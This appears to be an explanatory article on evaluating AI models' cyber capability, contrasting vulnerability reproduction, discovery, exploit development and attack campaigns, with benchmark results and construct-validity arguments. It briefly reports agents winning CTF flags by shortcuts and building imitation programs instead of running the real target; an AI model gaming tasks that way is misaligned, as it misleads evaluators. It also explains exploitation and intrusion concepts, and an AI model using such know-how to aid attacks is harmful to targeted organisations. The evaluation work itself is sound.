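# Reproducing Known Software Vulnerabilities, Discovering New Ones, Building Exploits and Running Attacks: What Tests of AI Systems Show About Each

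## What reproducing, discovering, exploiting and attacking each involve

AI companies, universities and government institutes test language models on computer-security work, and the results are often called "cyber capability", a term that covers four activities. Reproduction means producing an input that triggers a vulnerability someone else has already found, usually with the help of a description. Discovery means finding a vulnerability that nobody has reported, with no hint that it exists or where it is. Exploit development means turning a vulnerability into a program or input that lets an attacker do something forbidden, such as run their own code on somebody else's machine. An attack campaign is a sustained operation against real targets, from selecting them to reaching a goal such as stealing data.

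People did all four long before language models existed, and the vocabulary comes from their work. Tests of AI add the terms "agent" and "scaffold". An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a shell (for giving a computer typed commands) and a debugger (for watching another program run). The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. The workers in the example below are people, but an agent in any of their places would have the same job.

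### The bug in the image library

Imagine a library, a piece of ready-made code that other programs borrow, whose purpose is to read image files. Developers build most products partly out of such pieces, and the pieces may not have had the same security care as the product around them, as *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from CERT/CC, points out. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988.)

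Some image formats include a colour table, which lists the colours in the picture, and a number giving the table's length. The invented library sets aside memory for 256 colours, then copies in as many as that number specifies without checking that they fit. This works with ordinary files. If the number is 300, the library writes 44 colours too many, and at three bytes each, 132 bytes land in memory set aside for something else. This is a memory error, and the bug that causes it is the missing check.

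A bug is any mistake in a program. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Many bugs, such as a rounding error in a total, don't allow this. Some vulnerabilities involve no bug, since CERT/CC also counts configuration and design decisions among the causes. Even official documents use the term loosely. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects well over a dozen definitions, including "the inability to withstand adversity". The missing check in the image library is a vulnerability because the image files come from strangers. If the library only read pictures drawn by its own programmer, the missing check would be little more than a bug.

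### Reproducing it from a report

Suppose a user has reported the bug and the maintainers have released a patch (an update that fixes a vulnerability) that makes the program reject any colour table longer than 256 entries. A researcher now wants to reproduce the problem in the old version. She has the old source code and the report, which may be two sentences long. She may also have the patch, which nearly identifies the faulty line.

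She must produce a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows the vulnerability is real, often only by crashing the program. Here it is an image file with a false number in it. Most of her effort goes into making the rest of the file valid enough for the library to read as far as the colour table.

The file may work without causing a crash, because the 132 stray bytes may land in memory that the program never uses again. So she builds the library with a sanitizer, which adds code that reports memory errors as they happen. A sanitizer report shows that some memory error occurred, but it may not be the one in the bug report, so she also runs the file on the patched version, where it should cause no error. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a set of tests built on vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine V8, automates both checks. One of its marks requires a sanitizer report on the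 old build, and a stricter one requires a crash on the old build and a clean exit on the fixed one. An automatic check like these, which decides whether an attempt has succeeded, is called an oracle.

She can try a thousand files in an afternoon on her own machine, and the failed ones use up only time and electricity.

### Finding it with no report

A year earlier, the bug is already in the library, but nobody knows about it. A second researcher has the source code, or perhaps only the compiled program, and no reason to suspect colour tables more than anything else the library handles.

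CERT/CC describes discovery as ranging from targeted software testing to a security-minded user noticing that something looks out of place. It distinguishes discovery from scanning, which means checking systems for vulnerabilities already on a list. Much of the targeted testing is fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software enormous numbers of altered or random inputs and watches for crashes, usually with a sanitizer switched on. In *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of exploit development, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) call fuzzing one of the most effective approaches to complex software. They draw many of their cases from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing widely used projects. A fuzzer would trigger the image bug once it happened to raise the number of colours while leaving the rest of the file valid.

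Other researchers find vulnerabilities by reading code, and may report them without a PoC. Wang and colleagues had no triggering inputs for the vulnerabilities that came from sources such as code audits, so they had to generate them. A researcher can therefore reproduce a vulnerability without having discovered it, or discover one without reproducing it. For example, someone reading code might spot a missing check and write a correct report, but never make a file that triggers the bug.

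Someone searching for new vulnerabilities produces a bug report, which is harder to grade than a proof of concept for a known one. A crash proves that a bug exists, but not whether somebody has already reported it, whether an untrusted file can trigger it in programs that use the affected library, or whether anything worth protecting is at risk. The maintainers settle those questions, sometimes much later, and there is no patched version yet to compare against. A wrong report wastes their time as well as the researcher's. Missing a bug is worse in a way, because a month's search that finds nothing looks the same whether or not the code is sound, and any missed bug is still there for the next person who looks.

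A vulnerability is a zero-day while the software's maintainers don't know about it and therefore have no fix. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. After disclosure, the vulnerability becomes an N-day, which is public and usually has a fix that some users have not installed. A very recent N-day is called a 1-day. CERT/CC avoids the phrase "zero-day vulnerability" in its own guidance and refers to newly discovered vulnerabilities for which no patch exists. The terms zero-day and N-day describe who knows about a vulnerability, not how severe it is.

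### From a crash to control of the program

The third researcher starts with the crashing file and wants control of the program that reads it. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if that effect is only to show that the vulnerability exists. The crashing file is already an exploit by that definition. Lee and Brumley object to tests of language models that count a crash as successful exploitation, because doing so hides most of the work of exploitation. A narrower definition is more useful here, in which an exploit gets the attacker something they should not have, while a PoC shows that the bug is real. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe a vulnerability as "not yet an attack".

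A crash happens when the program fails on its own damaged memory and the operating system stops it, which leaves the attacker with a program that no longer runs. To get further, the researcher has to make the 132 bytes overwrite important data with values that the program will go on to use as its own. The first success is usually small. She might change one number that the program uses as the length of some other piece of data. This is a primitive, a limited ability gained from a bug, such as reading or writing chosen memory, that a developer uses to build an exploit. With a false length in place, the program may return memory that should have stayed private, and what she learns from that memory may let her aim her next write. An exploit chain combines several primitives or vulnerabilities so that each makes the next possible.

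Lee and Brumley divide this progress into 16 separately checked steps, grouped into five tiers. An agent first reaches the faulty code, then triggers the bug, then gains limited capabilities inside the JavaScript engine's sandbox, then gains control over the whole process's memory, and finally runs code of its choosing. The first two tiers are roughly reproduction, and the other three are exploit development.

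A mitigation is a defence that makes a bug harder to exploit without removing it. Random memory layout moves the parts of a program to new addresses each time it starts, so a write aimed at an address from an earlier run misses its target. A sandbox restricts what the image reader can access, so a researcher who takes control of the reader controls little else and may need a second vulnerability to get out of the sandbox.

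For exploitation, the oracle has to test whether the agent has gained control of the machine. Wang and colleagues place a freshly generated secret, called a flag, where the agent has no legitimate way to read it. The agent must run code with privileges it should not have, fetch the flag and submit it. A second AI agent then reviews the record of the attempt to judge whether the first used the intended vulnerability or an easier route. The sanitizer that helps confirm a bug during reproduction has to be removed, because it stops the program at the first invalid memory access and would also stop any exploit. Wang and colleagues therefore rebuilt all their ordinary application targets without one.

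When an exploit fails in the laboratory, agents in ExploitGym can reset the target to a clean state, and those in ExploitBench can submit as many attempts as they like within their allotted turns. The main expense is skilled labour, and a reward from Google gives a rough idea of its price. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of the V8 bugs in Lee and Brumley's set, even though these bugs are already public. Many vulnerabilities have no public exploit. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a study by Householder and colleagues that found public exploit code for 3,164 (about 4%) of 75,807 entries in CVE, the public numbered list of known vulnerabilities. The count excludes exploits that their owners keep private.

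### Attacking an organisation that runs the library

The attacker in the example wants customer records to sell, and he starts with only that goal and whatever tools he has made, bought or borrowed. He chooses an insurance company whose website lets customers upload photographs of dented cars, and whose server uses the image library to shrink them. Nobody has given him a target, the company's source code or a file that crashes the version of the library the server runs.

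Even a perfect exploit gets the attacker only as far as the photograph server. The customer records are probably on another machine, so he has to reach it, find the records and get them out while a security team may be watching. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK, in which getting into the network is one of many tactical goals. Others are target selection, persistence and evasion. Target selection is choosing which organisation, and which of its systems, to go after. Persistence is keeping a foothold in a network after gaining it. Evasion is keeping the defenders from noticing or stopping the intrusion. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that in April the catalogue split evasion into stealth, meaning concealment, and defence impairment, meaning damage to the security mechanisms.

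An attacker has no oracle, meaning a reliable check on whether the attack has succeeded. Someone stealing a company's records succeeds by obtaining them, but may not know whether they are complete or whether the company has been tracking the intrusion for a week. Researchers who want to measure attacks safely often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks, where they can set a goal and check whether an agent reaches it.

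A failed attack can make the next attempt harder. If an attacker crashes a photograph server, an administrator may investigate, and the company may then install the patch, shut him out and call the police. He also has to keep succeeding for some time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes the incidents that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, puts the median time between a break-in and its detection at 14 days, and at 122 days for espionage cases.

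### Attacks that skip steps

Attackers often break in without reproducing a known vulnerability, discovering a new one or building an exploit, so the four activities are not necessarily steps in a sequence. CERT/CC notes that a security incident may involve malware, exploits or vulnerabilities "or none of these", and the insurance company's attacker could have bought an employee's password instead.

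Two large collections of cases show how common the other routes are. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of the breaches in the company's annual study began with an exploited vulnerability, so more than two thirds began in some other way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that the share was 20% a year earlier, and that exploitation ranked ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in 19 editions. Kutscher gives almost the same share for Mandiant's cases, 32%, followed by voice phishing (persuading someone by phone to grant access) at 11% and access left over from an earlier compromise at 10%. SecurityWeek adds stolen credentials, at 9%. Both collections describe roughly 2025, so although they are a fair guide to how attackers usually get in, they reveal little about anything the AI models of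 2026 have changed.

Attackers who do exploit a vulnerability can often use an old one. The CERT guide places a patch's release in the middle of a longer process, since somebody still has to install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports Verizon's finding that, among 13,000 organisations, only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those known to be under attack had been completely fixed, and the median time to a full patch was 43 days. An attacker with an exploit for an N-day therefore has about six weeks to use it on a typical victim, and doesn't need to discover a new vulnerability.

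It is harder to say how often attacks begin before a patch is available. Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could determine the order from public records for 366 vulnerabilities, and evidence of a patch came before evidence of exploitation for 307 of them. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most exploitation dates in the public records are the days on which a catalogue listed the vulnerability, which can be long after the first attack, and because a few very early attacks can make a mean negative. Both orders occur, but neither figure is good enough to show which is more common.

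Different people or groups, who may never have met, can find a bug, write the exploit and carry out the theft. Kutscher describes criminals who specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group, such as a ransomware crew. The median time for that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Most vulnerabilities have no recorded attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found evidence of exploitation for 3,758 vulnerabilities in a database with 418,263 CVE records, or under 1%. They do not count a published proof of concept as exploitation, and they note that missing evidence does not prove that no attack took place.

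| Activity | Input | Output | Success check | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Description of a known bug, old source code, sometimes the patch | A PoC that triggers that bug | Sanitizer report or crash on the old version, clean run on the fixed one | Time; unlimited private retries |
| Discovery | The software alone | A report of a new vulnerability, usually with a PoC | Maintainers confirm that it is real, new and a security matter | Wasted search; false reports burden maintainers; missed bugs stay open |
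| Exploit development | A known vulnerability, often with a PoC | An input or program that gives forbidden access | Retrieval of a protected secret, or proof of running chosen code | Skilled time; a restart in the laboratory |
| Attack campaign | A goal, with whatever tools and access the attacker can get | Stolen data or another real effect on a chosen target | The attacker reaches the goal; no automatic check | Detection, lost access, a warned defender, arrest |

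## Why success at one task does not prove success at another

An agent that reproduces most of the bugs in a benchmark has not thereby shown that it can find new ones, build exploits or run attacks. Writers on AI risk often draw broader conclusions than their tests support. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a flag, and describes carefully chosen ones as "effectively approximating" a model's potential for real attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, presents a CTF suite as a test of "autonomous vulnerability discovery" and a meaningful proxy for the help the model could give attackers. It also acknowledges that such challenges are at best a proxy for real operations, which are less neatly defined and run against active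 defenders.

A model that does well at CTF may well be able to rob the insurance company in the earlier example. But a model could also earn the same score without being able to, so the score alone isn't enough to tell. Treating the four activities as one capability therefore goes beyond the evidence, even if a particular model turns out to be capable of all four.

### What a score is evidence of

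Psychologists had the same difficulty with personality tests, which are meant to measure attributes nobody can see. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the idea of construct validity, which AI researchers now borrow. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that a tester assumes the scores reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute its users say it measures.

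"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough for predicting sweaty palms, but claiming that the test measures anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. One check would be to threaten the students' money and see whether the scores still predict sweating.

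Cronbach and Meehl concluded that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A reproduction benchmark can thus be good evidence that an agent turns bug reports into PoCs but poor evidence that it finds bugs. They also wrote that one test can stand in for another only if the two correlate so closely that neither has any appreciable reliable variation of its own. Otherwise the tester has to keep both measurements or show which construct lies behind them.

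Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways a test can fail. It may leave out important parts of what it is meant to measure, which he called construct underrepresentation. Or its scores may depend on something irrelevant, which can make the test too hard or too easy for some test-takers. Security tests have both problems. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model under Meta's risk framework, states that its CTF and exploit tasks cover too little of what an attacker does inside a company. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) separates flags won by genuine exploitation from flags won by shortcuts. On Cybench, a CTF collection that many developers use, the median rate of capturing a flag across six models was 36% of runs, and only 62% of those flags were genuine.

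AI researchers have started to check their benchmarks for such faults. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues advise measuring each component of an ability separately, and "cyber capability" has several components. *CyberBinGym* (2026) does this for two of them, checking separately for a crash and an exploit on the same tasks. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, avoids combining its findings into a single risk trajectory because they measure different constructs.

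### What a reproduction test leaves out

In *CyberGym*, a reproduction benchmark by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), the agent receives the source code of a real program and a short description of a bug that the program's developers have since fixed. From the description, the agent knows that a bug exists, which removes a large uncertainty. If the first fifty files it writes to trigger the bug fail, it still has good reason to write another, unlike someone searching unexamined code.

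The description also shortens the search, since it usually gives the bug's approximate location, type and root cause. Lee and Brumley also supply the patch, and they think reaching the patched code is mostly a matter of reading it.

When a benchmark provides a ready-made environment, somebody else has also chosen the target and made it run. *ReproBench* (2026) shows how much work that setup can take. Its agents had to reproduce 30 vulnerabilities in internet-connected devices from scratch, including obtaining each device's built-in software and getting it to run. In 45.3% of runs, the agent built an imitation of the vulnerable program and never ran the real one. The model glm-5.2 outperformed gpt-5.5 largely because it kept trying longer to obtain the software, a difference that a benchmark with a ready-made environment cannot measure.

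Nobody is defending the program either, and the agent has source code that an outside attacker may lack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), results from tests where models analyse source code do not reliably transfer to settings where the attacker cannot see it.

Wang, Shi and colleagues had good reasons to build the benchmark around reproduction. The results of open-ended searches depend heavily on luck, and the fuzzing literature recommends 30 runs of 24 hours each for a fair comparison, which would cost too much with AI agents. They also point out that reproduction is itself hard. In one respect it is harder than discovery, because the agent has to trigger one particular bug, whereas an agent searching for new vulnerabilities can use any bug it finds. An agent could therefore, in principle, be better at discovery than at reproduction.

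### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an agent works on a program that nobody has prepared for it. All the numbers here are invented. It has a 5% chance of finding a usable bug. If it finds one, it has a 25% chance of turning the bug into an exploit that works with the defences switched off. If it gets that far, it has a 16% chance of defeating the mitigations. Its chance of getting through all three steps in one attempt is

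0.05 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

This product does not include the agent's reproduction score. An agent that reproduces 90% of the bugs described to it could have a 5% or a 0.5% chance of finding one unaided, and the final figure would be ten times higher in the first case.

Separate benchmarks can't supply the probabilities in this product either, because each probability is conditional on the step before. The 25% has to be the agent's success rate at exploiting bugs it would find itself. An exploitation benchmark measures its success rate on bugs that other people found and the benchmark's makers selected, which may be easier or harder to exploit.

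A chance of 0.2% sounds reassuring, but the agent can try again. It fails on any one attempt with probability 0.998, so if the attempts are independent it succeeds at least once in a thousand with probability

1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 0.86, or about 86%.

The chance of at least one success passes 50% after about 350 attempts. If an attempt costs a few dollars and nobody is watching, a very low success rate per attempt gives little protection.

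Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose the 0.2% is an average over many programs, and the agent has a 10% chance per attempt on one in fifty of them and no chance on the rest. If it makes all thousand attempts on one randomly chosen program, its chance of success is only about 2%, because it will almost certainly succeed if the program is one of the one in fifty and can't succeed otherwise. If it makes each attempt on a different program, the figure goes back to about 86%. Repeated attempts help when an agent fails by chance, but not when it lacks some idea the program requires, and a model that has misread a piece of code may well misread it the same way next time.

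Results from CyberGym suggest that different models tend to succeed on the same bugs. In the runs by Wang, Shi and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the bugs, GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% and DeepSeek-V3 reproduced 3.6%. If their successes had been independent, these three models together would have reproduced about 23%, and the six other models tested could only have raised that figure. All nine together reproduced 18.6%. Wang, Shi and colleagues stress how little the models overlapped, and the combined total was well above the best single model's 11.9%. But the models still overlapped more than they would have if their successes were independent, presumably because some bugs were easy for most of them and others were too hard for all of them. Repeated runs of a single model probably overlap even more. These rates come from 2025 models and are long out of date, but the reason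 for the overlap is not specific to weak models.

An attacker on a live, monitored network faces a further limit, because a failed attempt can end the campaign. Suppose each attempt still has a 0.2% chance of success, and one failure in twenty raises an alarm that shuts the attacker out for good. Each attempt then has about a 5% chance of ending the campaign in detection (99.8% × 0.05). An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens will succeed only about 4% of the time.

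The contrast with 86% is somewhat exaggerated, since a sensible attacker practices first. Anyone can get the image library in the earlier example, so he can make his thousand attempts on a copy at home and send the insurance company only the file that works. He can't copy the layout of the company's network, the settings on its servers or the habits of its security team, so he can't practice against them. Private retries therefore help most in discovery and exploit development, and much less once the attacker is inside the network.

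### The case for a single general ability

There is a serious argument that success at one task does predict success at another. Reading unfamiliar code, keeping track of what a program holds in memory, guessing at a cause and testing the guess are useful in all four activities, and in ordinary programming too. If one general ability in code and reasoning drives performance on all of them, a model that improves at one will improve at the rest, and a cheap test could predict the results of expensive ones. Wang, Shi and colleagues capped one set of runs at about $2 per bug, a tiny fraction of the cost of a long search for new vulnerabilities or a simulated attack on a company.

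Benchmark results support this view. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked models on many benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. Other studies use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the differences between scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single factor accounts for 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. In human intelligence tests, a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60%.

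The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees the same pattern, arguing that the cyber skills of recent general-purpose models continue a long-standing trend. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance* reports a similar view from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute thought the cyber skill of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was probably a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

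Even Cronbach and Meehl give some support to the view that success at some tasks is evidence of success at others. They discuss a questionnaire that compares a young person's interests with those of people in various occupations, using a separate scale for each occupation. If researchers followed people for years and found that thirty of the scales predicted careers as the theory said they should, Cronbach and Meehl thought it would be quibbling to have no confidence in a thirty-first that had not been checked. By the same reasoning, a model's excellent results on everything it has been tested on are some reason to expect it to do well on an untested security task.

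Epoch AI applies this idea in its Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale. A curve fitted to each benchmark gives a model's expected score at any point on that scale.

### Predicting across models and proving something about one

The correlations describe how models compare with one another but don't establish what any one model can do. If five hypothetical models reproduced 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of known bugs and exploited 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% of them, respectively, the correlation would be perfect, yet the best model would still fail to exploit 95% of the bugs. Researchers could calculate a model's exploitation rate from its reproduction rate, but only because someone had already run the exploitation test on all five. A cheaper test can replace a more expensive one only after people have run both often enough to learn how the results are related, and only while that relation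 holds in newer models. Researchers can't gather the scores needed to learn such a relation for attacks on real companies.

The correlations are also weaker evidence of a shared ability than they look. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Similarly, height and reading skill are correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age, even though they are separate traits. Krakauer tried to allow for this by looking at models from one period at a time. On a set of four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group has just four models, so the drop may be due to chance.

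Like age, model size may partly explain why scores on different tasks rise and fall together. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results seemed to be a proxy for model size. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical fact that scores are correlated from the theory that a single capacity causes the correlation. The same correlation could come from shared training data.

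Researchers have not agreed on the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement mainly to changing populations of models and to benchmark sets that cover too little. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found two. The second was of borderline significance and looked like skill at agent tasks combined with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics.

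A correlation of 0.68 falls well short of Cronbach and Meehl's standard for substituting one test for another, since it accounts for less than half of the variation in the models' rankings. Individual models can also depart far from the trend. In CyberGym, three models that were trained to fix ordinary software bugs, and were good at it, reproduced fewer than 2% of the vulnerabilities. Lee and Brumley found that publicly available models routinely crashed Chrome's JavaScript engine but almost never went on to run arbitrary code, though the two tasks are closely related. A combined security score would not necessarily help. Most of the about fifteen cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI combined measured exploit building, so a high total is weak evidence of skill at discovery.

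The general-ability argument is a good reason to run cheap tests first and save the expensive ones for the models that do well. It is also a reasonable basis for forecasting what the next generation of models will do. But a claim that a particular model finds unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested software should be supported by examples of ones it has found.

### What a failed test leaves open

A model's failure at discovery or exploitation also doesn't prove that it can't help an attacker. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a disappointing result has several possible explanations, including a test that doesn't measure the construct and a badly designed experiment. OpenAI's o4-mini did poorly on CyberGym despite strong coding results elsewhere. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that the model often stopped to ask the user for confirmation instead of acting. The score therefore understated the model's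 skill, which is an example of Messick's irrelevant difficulty. A user who replied "go ahead" might have got much more out of the model.

A model may also score poorly because the tester did too little to draw out its abilities. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that better software around the model would probably raise its scores. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* notes that a fuller assessment would include malicious fine-tuning, meaning extra training designed to bring out harmful abilities. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance on two simulated networks kept rising with no plateau as the models received more computing power during the attempt, so a model that fails with one amount may succeed with more.

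A test can also miss a rare success by chance. A tester who ran the invented agent a hundred times would have about an 82% chance (0.998^100) of seeing no successes, even though the same agent would probably succeed at least once in a thousand independent attempts. Bean and colleagues describe a study in which repeated trials revealed such rare successes on tasks that the models usually failed.

Even a real inability to do one task may matter little when people and models work together. Suppose the invented agent could never find a bug. It would have no chance of producing an exploit alone, but if a person gave it a usable bug, its chance would be 0.25 × 0.16, or 4%. That is twenty times the 0.2% chance of the agent that does everything itself. Many attacks need no new vulnerability anyway, as the break-ins with stolen passwords show. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,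 groups linked to governments have used AI to analyse vulnerabilities that were already public, develop ways of avoiding detection and write code for hacking tools. A model could help with all of that and still score zero in a search for zero-days. To show that a model gives attackers no help, a tester would have to compare what people achieve with and without it on the work attackers actually do.

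## Tests that ask an AI to reproduce a known vulnerability

When AI companies release a model, they often quote its score on CyberGym, the reproduction benchmark mentioned above. The best score was 11.9% in June 2025, and a little over a year later several companies were claiming more than 90%. Agents taking this test are given a description of each bug, and they do much worse on similar bugs without one.

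### How CyberGym works

The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. When a fuzzer crashes a program, the service saves the input, reports the bug to the developers and keeps rerunning the input on newer versions until the crash stops. Each bug therefore comes with a working PoC and an approximate date for the fix. Wang and colleagues searched the code changes from the last day before the crash stopped, found the one that fixed the bug, and kept the code from just before and after it. They had GPT-4.1 turn the developers' note on that change into a short description, typically about 24 words, and discarded bugs whose notes were vague or covered several problems.

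The final set has 1,507 bugs from 188 projects, disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. The projects include FFmpeg, which handles video, and OpenSSL, which handles encryption. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, while the median fix changes seven lines in one file.

In the standard test, the agent gets the unfixed source code, a description of the vulnerability, and a way to run the unfixed program with a sanitizer on. It writes an input file, submits it, reads the program's output and tries again. A file counts as a success if it causes a sanitizer crash in the unfixed program but not in the fixed one.

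One successful run resembles the image-library example. The description named a function in GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program, that did not check whether one part of a file was at least five bytes long. The agent, running GPT-4.1, searched the code for the function and found a sample file of the right format among the project's tests. It then wrote a tiny file with the unchecked part left empty, which triggered no error. When it added one byte, the sanitizer reported an invalid read.

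Wang and colleagues tested reproduction because open-ended searches are expensive and their results are noisy. Both problems would have been severe across the 188 projects. Thirty day-long runs on each project would take more than 15 years of running time per model. A full CyberGym run cost them about $3,000 in model fees, with extended reasoning switched off.

### What the description is worth

CyberGym has four levels, each giving the AI more information than the last, and Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on all of them. With only the code (Level 0), it reproduced 3.5% of the bugs. Adding the description of the bug (Level 1, the standard test) raised this to 9.4%. GPT-4.1 reached 13.1% at Level 2, which adds the crash trace, a list of the functions the program was running when it crashed, with file names and line numbers. Adding the patch and the fixed code (Level 3) raised the rate to 17.1%.

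The extra information raised the score almost fivefold, but even with the patch, GPT-4.1 failed on about five bugs in six. It seems to have struggled mainly to build a file that made the program reach the faulty code. It reproduced 43.5% of the bugs for which the fuzzer's own PoC was under ten bytes long. For bugs with PoCs of 100 bytes or more, which make up about two thirds of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 reproduced at most 6.4% in any size band.

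The 3.5% at Level 0 counts only cases where the agent's file triggered the one bug that the task was built around, so it is not a discovery rate. The agent may look for any bug, but it would normally get no credit for finding a different one, even if that bug were more serious.

Researchers had tested AI systems with and without vulnerability descriptions before CyberGym existed. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois tested GPT-4 on 15 publicly known vulnerabilities. It exploited 87% of them when given their CVE descriptions and 7%, or one of the 15, without them. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested four levels of hint on 40 vulnerabilities that had earned their finders a reward. An agent could get no hint, the general class of the weakness, the class plus the title of the original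 report, or the full details. Their own agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 5% with no hint and 67.5% with full details. Both studies required exploits, so their results show how much a description helps an attacker as well as someone reproducing a crash.

A newer benchmark shows how much a description of the vulnerability helps by testing a system with and without one. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source AI-agent projects and tested their own system, also called AgentXploit, in three modes. In the analysis-only mode, it had to identify the route from something an attacker controls to a dangerous operation, without running the program, and it found 71.8% of the routes. In the exploit-only mode, it received a description of the vulnerability and had to make an attack work, which it did for 88.0%. In the end-to-end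 mode, it had to do both without a description and succeeded on 59.3%.

The end-to-end runs measured how often the system could exploit vulnerabilities it had found itself, a rate that was only assumed in the previous section's invented calculation. In the first of three runs, the system found 52 of the 72 routes and exploited 43 of those 52, or 83%. This is close to the 88% it achieved when it was given the description, so in this case the separate exploitation score was a fair guide to its performance on bugs it had found. Of its 29 failures, 20 happened because it never found the vulnerability.

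| Test | Agent | With description | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 2024 (exploits) | GPT-4 | 87% | 7% |
| BountyBench, 2025 (exploits) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 5% |
| CyberGym, 2025 (crashes) | GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| AgentXploit-Bench, 2026 (exploits) | AgentXploit with gpt-5.1-codex | 88.0% | 59.3% |

The gap is much narrower in the last row, perhaps partly because the models are better. But Liang and colleagues designed AgentXploit for this kind of search, and 22 of the 72 vulnerabilities come from one project on which it did unusually well. OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent Codex, running the same model, scored 38.4% without a description, or 46.3% when allowed as many tokens (the units of text for which model use is billed) as AgentXploit.

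### Finding some bug or the intended one

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on CyberGym, removed the description altogether in *CyberGym-E2E* (E2E stands for end to end). In each of 920 tasks from 139 projects, the agent gets an old version of a program and has to find a bug, write a PoC and patch the code. The researchers then check whether the patch stops the crash from the agent's PoC, whether the project's tests still pass, and whether the patch also stops the crash from the original PoC. If it stops the original crash, the agent has probably found the bug that the task was built around.

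GPT-5.4 crashed the program in 67.9% of the tasks. In 65.9% it also fixed what it had found without breaking the tests. But it found and fixed the intended bug in only 22.2%.

Claude Opus 4.6's results on CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E can be roughly compared because both benchmarks draw on OSS-Fuzz. Given a description of each bug, Opus reproduced 66.6% of those in CyberGym, according to *CyberGym Benchmark*, a wiki page that collects results. With no description and no spending limit, it caused some crash in 66.3% of the CyberGym-E2E tasks and found and fixed the intended bug in 26.2%. The tasks differ, and the 26.2% counts only bugs that Opus also patched, although it rarely failed to patch the intended bug after finding it. Opus caused some crash without a description about as often as it reproduced a described bug, but it found the intended bug unaided much less often.

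The higher figure is the fairer measure of bug-finding, since someone searching for new vulnerabilities can count any they find. It still overstates how well the agent would do on current software, because an old version of a program also contains all the bugs that people have since fixed. Today's version has only the bugs that nobody has found and any that developers have added since.

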